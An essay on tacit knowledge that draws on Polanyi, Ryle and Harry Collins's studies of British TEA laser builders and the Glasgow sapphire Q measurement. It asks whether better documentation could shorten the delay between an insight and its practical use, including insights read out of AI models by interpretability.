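# Tacit knowledge as a barrier between scientific insight and practice

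## What tacit knowledge is, and how it could slow the use of an insight

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not put into words, and in some cases perhaps could not. A doctor who recognises a disease at the bedside has it, and so does anyone who can ride a bicycle. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which someone has stated in words, equations, diagrams or code, so others can store and copy it without the author's help. The distinction comes from mid-twentieth-century philosophy. Sociologists of science took it up in the 1970s, when Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. Researchers have since applied it to weapons programmes, factories and, recently, artificial intelligence.

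Even when a discoverer has stated a discovery clearly, other people may not be able to use it right away. If part of the knowledge they need is tacit, somebody has to spend time supplying what the statement leaves out.

### Polanyi and the bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the idea its best-known formula, "we can know more than we can tell", in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He had already used the example of riding a bicycle in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). Polanyi observed that he could ride without being able to tell how he kept his balance, and that a rider might even have a mistaken theory of how balancing works and still ride. Such a rider knows how to make the right movements, since he makes them every time, but he cannot say what they are.

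Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Polanyi called knowledge of a thing focal when we attend to the thing, and subsidiary when we only rely on it for something else. Subsidiary knowledge is tacit to the extent that the person cannot list the particulars he relies on. Switching attention to those particulars also disrupts the skill, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and spoils his stroke.

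Tacit knowledge includes physical skill with tools and also judgment, such as an experienced practitioner's sense of what will work and which calculations to trust. On Polanyi's account, a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it to patients, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects with authority. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, also held that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

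Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a performance into its elementary movements, can identify some of what a skilled person does and may help in training. But he thought that a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them, and that every instruction leaves a gap that the pupil must bridge by intelligent effort. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces, he called the rules of an art maxims, which can guide a person who integrates them into practical knowledge but cannot replace that knowledge.

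Cyclists know tacitly how to keep a bicycle upright, and although the rule they follow can be written as an equation, nobody learns to ride by reading it. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, explained that a novice quickly learns to steer towards the side on which the bicycle is leaning, so that it follows a curve and the turn holds it up. By equating torques he obtained R = v²/(g sin A), where R is the radius of the curve, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and A the angle of lean. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 15 metres. At half that speed it is under 4 metres, so a slow rider has to steer much more sharply to stay up.

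A modified bicycle illustrates the same point for people who can already ride. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes how welder friends of Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, gave him a bicycle with a gear that turned the front wheel the opposite way from the handlebar. Sandlin could not ride it, even though one sentence fully explains the change.

### A definition that evidence can bear on

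Polanyi concluded that all knowledge ultimately has a tacit structure, because nobody can use a statement without understanding it, and understanding is itself tacit. He may be right, but a notion that broad is of little help in predicting delays. A recipe that works for any careful reader and one that works for nobody both depend on tacit understanding in his sense, so the notion doesn't help us tell them apart.

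Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of science and technology, define tacit knowledge more narrowly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". The book chapter version, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the full definitions. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and so can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has completely formulated in this way, and perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone do not transfer it. This suggests testing whether a capable stranger can do the task after receiving only the file.

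Tacit knowledge can cause delay because it spreads from person to person, which is one reason people learn so many occupations by apprenticeship. It can also be lost. Skills decay without practice and vanish if no new generation learns them, whereas widely copied documents survive anything short of a social catastrophe. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skills of Stone Age flint workers, but they had to work the craft out again for themselves because they had no sufficient set of instructions. *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* concludes that recovering such knowledge is not necessarily any easier than acquiring it the first time. Recreating know-how by trial and error because the available instructions are not enough to copy from is usually called reinvention.

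### Secret, uncodified and uncodifiable

Secrecy and tacitness are different barriers. People who cannot reproduce a technique often suspect, sometimes rightly, that someone is withholding information. But secret knowledge can be explicit, like a document locked in a safe, and once it is disclosed or stolen, passing it on takes about as long as copying a file. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on this distinction. They point out that much of the explicit knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons had long been public, and ask whether it would have been enough to build them. If secrecy were the only barrier, publication would have removed most of it.

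Uncodified knowledge is knowledge that nobody has yet written down. The people who have it may never have needed to explain it, or may not notice that they are doing anything worth mentioning. Polanyi's motion studies deal with this sort of knowledge. Before the study, the performer could not name his movements, and afterwards somebody could. Turning such knowledge into explicit instructions is called codification. It takes work, but may be very useful. Telling a beginner that a bicycle stays up more easily while it is moving quickly teaches him something he might otherwise have learned by falling several times.

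Uncodifiable knowledge is knowledge that nobody could write down. Claims that knowledge is uncodifiable are much harder to establish, because people may have gone a long time without explaining something only because they didn't try very hard. Tacit knowledge is still commonly described this way. The Independent, in a newspaper article on whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented, defined it as "the kind of knowledge that cannot be written down" and gave cycling as an example. Wertheim's equation is evidence against that definition. So far, though, nobody has written a text about cycling that spares the reader the practice, and a skill may be uncodifiable in this sense even when correct and useful instructions for it exist.

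Forecasts of how long an insight will take to reach use should distinguish uncodified knowledge from uncodifiable knowledge. If the missing knowledge is merely uncodified, more careful writing shortens the delay and could in principle remove it. If some of the knowledge is uncodifiable, some delay will remain however thorough the documentation is, unless someone builds a machine that does the job instead.

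### Knowing that and knowing how

A second gap is between understanding why something works and being able to make it work, and it can remain even after everything has been explained. Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher, gave the classic account of it in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagines a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he cannot tell which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

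Ryle argues that telling the player when each maxim applies would not be enough, because he could also apply that information well or badly. He would then need more information about how to apply it, and so on without end. Ryle adapts a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to show the same regress in pure reasoning. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, and still does not see it. More statements of this kind do not help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Ryle concludes that nobody can build knowing how out of pieces of knowing that, so a teacher has to train a pupil in methods as well as tell him truths.

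Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a teacher can impart a truth relatively suddenly but can teach a procedure only gradually (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). If he is right, we should expect some delay between an insight and its use, even when readers have a faultless account of it.

Ryle wrote that rules belong in manuals for novices and help the half-trained. His argument did not depend on knowledge that can't be put into words, and he allowed that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He even rejected the suggestion that a good chess player who has never formulated the maxims must know them "implicitly". This separates him somewhat from Polanyi, for whom the trouble is that the expert cannot tell all he knows. In Ryle's example, a chess player tells his opponent everything he can think of,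 and the opponent still plays no better.

Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a separate kind of knowledge from knowing that something is true. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that it is not. On their view, you know how to swim if you know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim, and you grasp this fact in a suitably practical way. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) replies that this last condition does not answer the objection that a person could know such a fact and still not know how to swim. The dispute matters little for estimating delays, because neither side thinks that watching a swimmer and being told "that is a way in which you could swim too" is enough to enable a non-swimmer to swim.

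Know-how is also different from having the means to act. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspected that many people had confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A chemist waiting for a reagent has a supply problem, so her wait is not evidence of tacit knowledge.

### Reading knowledge out of an AI model

These distinctions bear on a proposal called microscope AI, a name coined by Nick Cammarata. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, without letting it act in the world. They would then look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, but warns that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI studying the inner workings of neural networks, believed. Hubinger contrasts Google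 Translate, which gives its users translations, with an interface that would give them all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. The proposal is meant to be safer because people could use what an advanced system had learned without building an agent that pursues goals of its own. It depends on interpretability, research that tries to work out what a model has learned from its internal workings. Olah hoped that interpretability could eventually turn a network into code that people can understand, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. But he agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, and placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere.

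If interpretability did all this, it would produce explicit knowledge, in code, text or diagrams, and people would still have to use it. Hubinger describes that step only briefly, saying that the insights would inform action either through a human in the loop or in some automated way. Automation might not require people to learn much. With a human in the loop, the readers would be in the position of Ryle's chess player with his list of maxims, or of a laboratory that has received another laboratory's paper.

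If people read out a model's knowledge and understood it, would they still need a period of practical learning before they could use it? Here, understanding a finding means being able to state it and explain why it holds, which is roughly what a reader of a good scientific paper can do. This is weaker than what Ryle called workshop-possession of knowledge, which includes being able to use it. He contrasted that with museum-possession, and gave the example of a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a neighbouring village. If understanding meant workshop-possession, people who understood the model's knowledge could already use it, by definition. How much more people with the weaker understanding would have to learn, and how long that would take, are empirical questions. The closest evidence comes from cases in which competent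 people tried to do what a publication described.

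## Why published instructions did not suffice for lasers and sapphire measurements

In the early 1970s several British laboratories tried to copy a new gas laser from Canada. Physicists had been trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence research laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its designers used pulses too short for an arc to form, and kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the path of the beam instead of along it. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure".

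The TEA laser was small and fairly cheap. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A later version, the double discharge laser, used a preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse. It could take several weeks to build because some of its parts needed complicated machining. A competent laboratory that spent many months on such a device, or failed to build it, probably lacked know-how rather than money.

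### How the laboratories learned to build it

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the ability to build the laser spread. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of it, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were building one: a government defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories, and searched research grant applications, which turned up four, and papers citing the original ones, which turned up one. All of these were already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

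A working laser was the test of whether a laboratory had learned the technique. According to *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview about Collins's career, such a laser made whatever it pointed at smoke or burst into flames, so there was little room for argument. Collins began the study as a master's dissertation, before he had heard of tacit knowledge. He thought of the physicists as people learning a language, and added Polanyi's term only after a referee suggested it.

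Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. In four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, somebody had gone to work or study at the source laboratory. Physicists often came home from a visit, built a laser that did not work, and then telephoned or went back.

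They learned little from the literature except who had done what. A journal had rejected the Canadians' first article because its referee did not find it particularly interesting, and most British physicists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A journal article followed in June, with more detail but not enough to build the laser. About thirteen papers citing that article then appeared each quarter.

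### Electrodes, leads and intermediaries

One type of double discharge laser needed electrodes with a particular curved surface. The laboratory that had developed it gave others the equations for this curve, known as a Rogowski profile, and the impression that they had to machine it very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as he thought the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

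The laboratory that got stuck had all the equations it needed but didn't know that a rough approximation would do. Somebody could have explained this in one sentence, so the missing knowledge here could have been codified, although it hadn't been. However, the source laboratory could hardly have put that sentence in a paper, since it seems to have believed the opposite.

A similar problem arose with inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in current. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only earlier experience had enabled him to see why another laboratory's laser worked. It depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought insignificant. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the related example of a circuit diagram that shows a capacitor connected to the top electrode but not where to put the capacitor. Someone working from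 the diagram would naturally stand this large, heavy component on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would build a similar one.

Even the inventors did not understand the device very well. One of them told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A British group outside the sample built what it took to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up without knowing why it failed. Another physicist said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. At that stage, nobody could have written complete instructions, even if they wanted to.

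The knowledge missing from the papers seems to have been more than a set of facts, which anyone who had collected them could have passed on. Collins twice heard from people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. He later made this a general finding in *Changing Order* (1985), in a passage that the teaching page *Collins* reproduces. No scientist had succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built a working device. Even an informant who had built one and talked freely was unlikely to be enough without extended contact, and some learners never succeeded. The intermediaries understood the laser well enough to state what was known about it, but their pupils did no better than people who had only the papers. However, these are only two failures, and we don't know how good those intermediaries' particulars were.

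### How much secrecy explains

A sceptic could say the papers failed because their authors left things out on purpose, and Collins found a good deal of evidence for this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some physicists thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. Another physicist complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full scientific papers but withhold something.

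Laboratories also withheld information from visitors. No physicist reported an outright refusal, and nearly all told Collins that anybody could come and look around. But one visitor said his hosts had shown him roughly what their apparatus looked like but not how they managed to damage mirrors with it. Other hosts answered every question but volunteered nothing. This worked because visitors don't ask about a detail unless they know it matters. One scientist said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Physicists admitted to this tactic only when Collins pressed them on technical details.

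The main motive for secrecy was competition. University departments feared that larger laboratories would pick up their ideas and get ahead. Some did not know that others were working on the laser, but they still made no contact when Collins told them. He told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it did not follow this up. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to feel secure, and it helped almost everyone until the enquiries became a burden. Secrecy probably explains much of the loss over the electrodes, since the laboratory that could not machine them might otherwise have learned about the templates from another British group.

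Secrecy cannot explain all the failures. The Canadian laboratories that had sold patent rights still published details of their lasers, gave conference papers and received visitors from all over the world. One of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that requests for talks and lectures had halted his development work for a year. Collins found no sign of commercial or military secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. Visitors who closely examined a working laser, with hosts who hid nothing, still failed to build a working one when they went home. The hosts could not have explained the importance of a component they themselves thought insignificant.

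A visitor may find it hard to tell whether a host is withholding something or has never noticed it. Lynch (2013) discusses secrets for this sort of reason in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*. Collins later classed secrets as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and Lynch argues that they expose ambiguities in the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

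Secrecy weakens the most quoted part of the laser study. If authors wrote their papers mainly to claim priority, readers' failure to build a laser from them is poor evidence of what a full written account could do. In the 2021 interview, Physics Today quotes Collins as saying that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. His 1974 article describes the early papers much less favourably, and it is the better source because he wrote it while the work was going on.

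A paper written to be copied would be a fairer test, and Collins mentions one in a footnote. It had recently appeared in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* and contained scale drawings, electrical layouts, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that was trying to build a laser from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances they had given were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium ones and to have an outside firm machine them. Collins published before the outcome was known. After the call, the builders were no longer relying on the document alone, but the call could convey only words, so at least some of what they wanted to know was easy to say once they asked.

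The sample was also small, and covered one device over a few years. Collins called it untypical of science and probably unusually suitable for his argument, because the field was so new that few of the physicists would have learned its skills in their training. He did not claim that contact was indispensable. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a double discharge laser, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything about it. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one.

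### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a second case, a measurement that Russian physicists had been reporting for about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated it. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation here, because the physicists had published a book about their methods and travelled abroad to demonstrate them.

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. This interested the designers of gravitational wave detectors, which use mirrors to pick up extremely small movements, because a mirror with a high Q adds less noise to the signal. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the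 measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure.

To measure Q, the physicists hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, then switched off the field and used a laser to watch the vibration fade. By the standard definition of Q, the vibration's amplitude halves in a time of about 0.22 × Q/f, where f is the frequency. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the amplitude halves in about 37 minutes if Q is 4 × 10⁸ and in under five minutes if Q is 5 × 10⁷. Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which cannot be right at this frequency.

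The crystal can lose energy to the thread, the clamp that holds the thread and the remaining air. Any such loss makes the Q look lower than it is, and very little could make it look higher by accident. The skill was therefore in finding and removing losses. A group that missed one would get a disappointingly low Q, with no indication of the cause.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying 20 different suspensions, but reached a Q of only about 2 × 10⁷. He came back the next summer with another piece. He and the Glasgow physicists worked 90 hours in a week, and in June 1999 they measured a Q of over 10⁸. They got a similar result with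 sapphire grown in America, which counted against the suspicion that the Russians had special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The head of the Glasgow team said the main thing they had learned was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they used to accept it as the answer. Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed a figure. He had also found ways to do each run faster, which made so many runs practical.

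The twenty-year delay is a poor estimate of how long the skill took to learn. Collins says only that failure to transfer tacit knowledge caused at least some of it. The Cold War, and later the poverty of Russian science, had kept contacts weak, and some Western physicists doubted the results. Once the two groups began exchanging visits, success took about a year, including three weeks of work side by side. In July 1999, an Australian group also stated in a brief report that it had independently repeated the Russian results.

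### Trust and the willingness to keep trying

A physicist who cannot repeat a result has to decide whether to keep trying, which makes sense only if the result is real. One physicist told Collins that the helium–neon laser took so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. The Glasgow group faced the same problem with sapphire, because it was wasting its time if the Russians were wrong.

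A few days in Moscow convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Russians were right, although they did not see a high-Q measurement there. They were impressed by how carefully the Russians worked. In Glasgow, the changes Checkhov suggested improved the reading, and those he warned against made it worse. The Glasgow physicists remained confident in the Russians through months of failure, even after Checkhov, hearing of their three weeks of poor results, emailed that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and that this piece of sapphire was not as good as he had told them. Collins remarks that in a study of the paranormal, people would take such a sequence of events almost as disproof.

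This kind of trust could have kept them trying to reproduce a mistaken result, but they had better reasons to trust Checkhov than liking him. The claimed values violated no physical theory, and because accidental errors mostly lower Q, a low reading in Glasgow was weak evidence against a high one in Moscow.

Collins suggested that scientists report in their papers how hard the work was, a small change that would help people in this position. He imagined a team writing that its first success had taken about 17 months and 165 runs, and that a new sample now took around seven runs of two hours each. Scientists leave such details out because, under present conventions, they look like weakness. The information would be explicit and easy to supply. It would not teach anybody how to grease a thread, but readers would know how many failures to expect before giving up.

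### Five reasons why knowledge fails to pass

Collins used the sapphire case to classify the knowledge that people gain from personal contact but not from papers. He listed five kinds and acknowledged that real examples often belong to more than one.

Collins calls knowledge concealed when people hold it back or a journal has no room for it. For example, the Glasgow group had been pumping air out of its chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final run. Researchers would not normally report the pressure of a trial run in a paper. Concealed knowledge is usually explicit, and Collins did not find the category philosophically interesting.

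Mismatched salience occurs when an expert and a learner pay attention to different things, so the expert does not realise what the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask. The Glasgow team hung its crystals on threads about as long as those that a full-scale detector would need, while Checkhov made his as short as possible. The natural frequencies of a short thread are further apart, so the thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russians' book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic diagram, so readers had no way of telling that the thread's length mattered.

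Conveying ostensive knowledge requires pointing, demonstrating or feeling. The Russians' book said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but there were no words for exactly how much to use. Checkhov greased a thick silk thread with lard, wiped it, and hung the crystal in it so that it left a thin ring of grease. He then rehung the crystal on a finer thread lying in that ring. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. After one slightly low reading, a Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease and judged that there had not been quite enough. Checkhov also greased thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted this method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on which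 thread. Collins shows that the physicists had no adequate description of the right amount, but he does not show that one was impossible. Perhaps somebody could have weighed the grease or measured the width of the band.

With unrecognised knowledge, the expert does something without realising that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit on a visit. Collins puts the choice of thread and the way of clamping it partly in this category. Glasgow had been using steel piano wire, while the Russians used fine Chinese silk, having found by trial and error that other silk gave lower values. Neither group knew which of these details mattered until they worked together. The capacitor frame on the TEA laser is perhaps a clearer example, because a visitor could copy it and get a working laser without either side mentioning inductance. Once scientists understand why such a habit helps, they can describe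 it in a paper.

The last category, uncognised knowledge, covers things people do without knowing how, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins thought that people pass on these abilities only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Some philosophers hold that nobody will ever be able to explain them fully, but Collins left that question open. None of this knowledge seems to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared a broad language of science.

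Uncognised knowledge, the one category that might be impossible to codify even in principle, therefore played no visible part in the sapphire delay. Someone with enough understanding and a reason to mention it could probably have described most of what the Glasgow group lacked. This holds only for readers who already have the right background, because a newcomer to experimental physics would also have had to acquire uncognised abilities.

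### Replication in psychology

Scientists now publish far more detail than they did in 1970, and many put protocols, data and code online. If the only problem were that papers left out detail, this should have solved it. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 publicly funded Dutch projects, mostly in psychology, that set out to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed all 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and watched six of the experiments. They chose material for its relevance to Collins's ideas and did not compare teams that contacted the original authors with teams that did not. Their work can therefore show how the difficulties arise, but not how often or for how long they delay researchers.

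Many of the replicators had expected to simply follow the original procedure. One thought her team would only have to transfer the tasks to a newer version of the software. But the instructions turned out to be vague, or seemed to mean something different at each reading, and many replicators had to consult the original authors. An earlier study, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and Rietzschel's *Informal Laboratory Practices in Psychology*, makes this less surprising, since it reports that method sections differ in how much information they contain. Even a replicator who considered the original paper good said her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the authors. Analysing data takes no manual skill, and a complete set of code would presumably have answered many of her questions.

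The replicators tried to give their own successors better instructions by publishing detailed protocols, photographs and logbooks. But the manager of a laboratory taking part in several large joint replications told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that he regularly had to ask the people who wrote such protocols what they meant, and once went through the text with them in a video meeting. More thorough writing had not removed the need to ask questions, although words again seem to have been enough to answer many of them.

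Other skills did require practice. A research assistant who had to be strict and cold to put participants under stress learned this by copying her supervisor and rehearsing. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants, so that they knew how it felt. In another project, a researcher learned how to be suitably calm and gentle by watching old videos of the experiment. Recordings, though impersonal like documents, may therefore carry some of the ostensive knowledge that Collins thought required a visit. A third researcher advised a trainee to practise using an eye tracker on a roommate until she got a feeling for it, and gave her three telephone numbers in case she could not.

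Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also found differences from Collins's early work. Collins had argued that scientists repeat a study exactly only when they doubt it, but many of these psychologists wanted to confirm a result or measure it more precisely. He had also found that scientists argue about what counts as a successful replication after the results come in. The psychologists did most of their arguing beforehand because they pre-registered their studies, recording their methods and criteria before collecting data. In one project, where the original success rate had been 98 per cent, the team debated whether to require 50 or 75 per cent in the new study and chose 75 partly because they expected reviewers to prefer it.

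They needed such agreements because psychology has no sign of success as clear as a laser beam that makes the wall smoke. When a TEA laser did not work, everyone knew that the builders had missed something, because other TEA lasers worked. When a psychological effect fails to appear, the new team may have lacked some skill, or the original result may have been a fluke. Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress. You need to know the correct result to judge whether an experiment was competent, but you can only find that result through a competent experiment. Pre-registration did not always solve this problem. In one joint project, most laboratories met the agreed criteria for reproducing the original result and some did not. Part of the team later thought that the criteria had been too strict and that all the laboratories had succeeded, and the team argued for a long time about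 how to word the paper.

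## Kinds of tacit knowledge, and which can be written down or built into equipment

The laser builders and the psychologists could often get the knowledge they lacked by asking a question, but greasing a sapphire's thread or being suitably cold towards participants took practice. Collins's five reasons from 2001 mainly described how knowledge had failed to pass between two laboratories. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by how hard it is to make explicit, which is more relevant to whether better documents would shorten a delay.

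Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell others but have not. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the ability to keep one's balance, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in it, as they do a language. Collins also calls these weak, medium and strong tacit knowledge, respectively, according to *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of his book (Taber, 2013).

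Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two other reviewers, admitted that all his earlier writing had mixed the three kinds together. He thought nobody had separated them before because they usually occur together and feel the same. Whichever kind a learner lacks, he seems to need contact with someone who has it. A physicist who has learned something on a visit therefore can't tell from the experience whether a better paper would have taught him the same thing.

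### What would remove each barrier

Relational tacit knowledge, according to Collins, is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know. He counted much of what the laser builders had lacked as relational. Telling someone what they need to know removes the barrier and may take a minute, but finding out what to tell them can take months, as it did with the laser's electrodes.

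Collins thought that people can easily make such knowledge explicit, "at least a bit at a time". An expert cannot list everything that a stranger might not know, so the missing items tend to come out one by one, each after a failed attempt and a question. If the attempts are slow or expensive, this process can cause a long delay, even when each question is easy to answer.

Taber objected that relational tacit knowledge isn't tacit, because a person who knows something and fails to mention it has explicit knowledge, and the person who isn't told is ignorant. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a different difficulty, which is that "knowledge" seems the wrong word for something nobody knew. For example, physicists who copied a working laser gave theirs a short lead without knowing that the length mattered.

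Both objections to the word "tacit" may be right, but a reader who has only the paper still cannot build the laser. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, suggest that writers who call some knowledge tacit should always specify for whom and when, which settles much of the disagreement. For example, one laboratory knew explicitly that rough electrodes were good enough, and another did not know it at all.

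Somatic tacit knowledge is different because people cannot acquire it just by being told. Collins's example, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses, is typing. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned. Collins pointed out that a machine could scan a page and retype it as fast as any of them, and concluded that the limits on human typing come from our bodies, not the task.

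People can therefore overcome a somatic barrier through practice or machinery. Learning to ride a bicycle may take a few days of practice, and learning to play the violin well may take years. Instructions can shorten that time, but every new learner still has to train their own body. A machine may take longer to develop than one person takes to learn the skill, but later users can use it with little delay.

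Collective tacit knowledge concerns what is appropriate in a particular setting. Stephen Henry, a physician, gave the example of a written procedure for diagnosing a rash in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). The procedure depends on the patient finding the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, a threshold that varies between cultures. It also depends on the doctor being able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and so picking the right procedure. An author could add instructions on these points, but following them would require further judgments of the same sort.

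The known remedy is to spend time in the community. This probably takes an outsider months or years, as learning to speak naturally does, while a member needs no extra time. A document that is enough for a member may therefore be nearly useless to an outsider.

### How firm the division is

Collins claimed only that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and allowed that some genius might explain social life scientifically tomorrow. Taber was more sceptical of this limit, and argued that if people can detect cues to what is appropriate, somebody could in principle codify them and program them into a machine.

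Developments in artificial intelligence have since supported half of Taber's argument. In 2011, Henry thought it was probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably identify a rash that changed shape and place. Image classifiers can now recognise many skin conditions from photographs, and language models write fluently, although language was Collins's main example of collective knowledge. But engineers trained these systems on examples instead of writing down rules, and nobody has a full written account of what they learned. It seems that a machine can acquire at least some of what a community knows without anyone codifying it.

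Charles Lowney, a philosopher who also reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society, thought Collins had separated bodily skill too sharply from social fluency. A trained fighter may find a new and right response to a blow he has never met before, so his skill looks as adaptable as a speaker's. Collins answered that real activities contain all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, and the community decides what is right. This shows that fighting has collective rules, but not that the fighter's new response depends on them, so Collins's answer does not seem to refute Lowney's point about bodily skill.

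Henry also applied the division to his own study. He and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them while they watched the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, which people had merely failed to notice at the time. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which Henry thought might involve somatic knowledge. One patient was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than her previous one, a judgment that draws on collective knowledge of how doctors behave. The study can't establish how common each kind is, because interviews bring out only what people are able to say. But it suggests that recording people at work is an easy way to recover some of what they leave out.

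### The bicycle again

Riding a bicycle involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The tip that a bicycle stays up more easily at speed is relational tacit knowledge until somebody passes it on. In a passage reproduced on an economist's blog, Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins says that balancing takes somatic tacit knowledge and riding in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge. He thought that Polanyi had missed the collective part.

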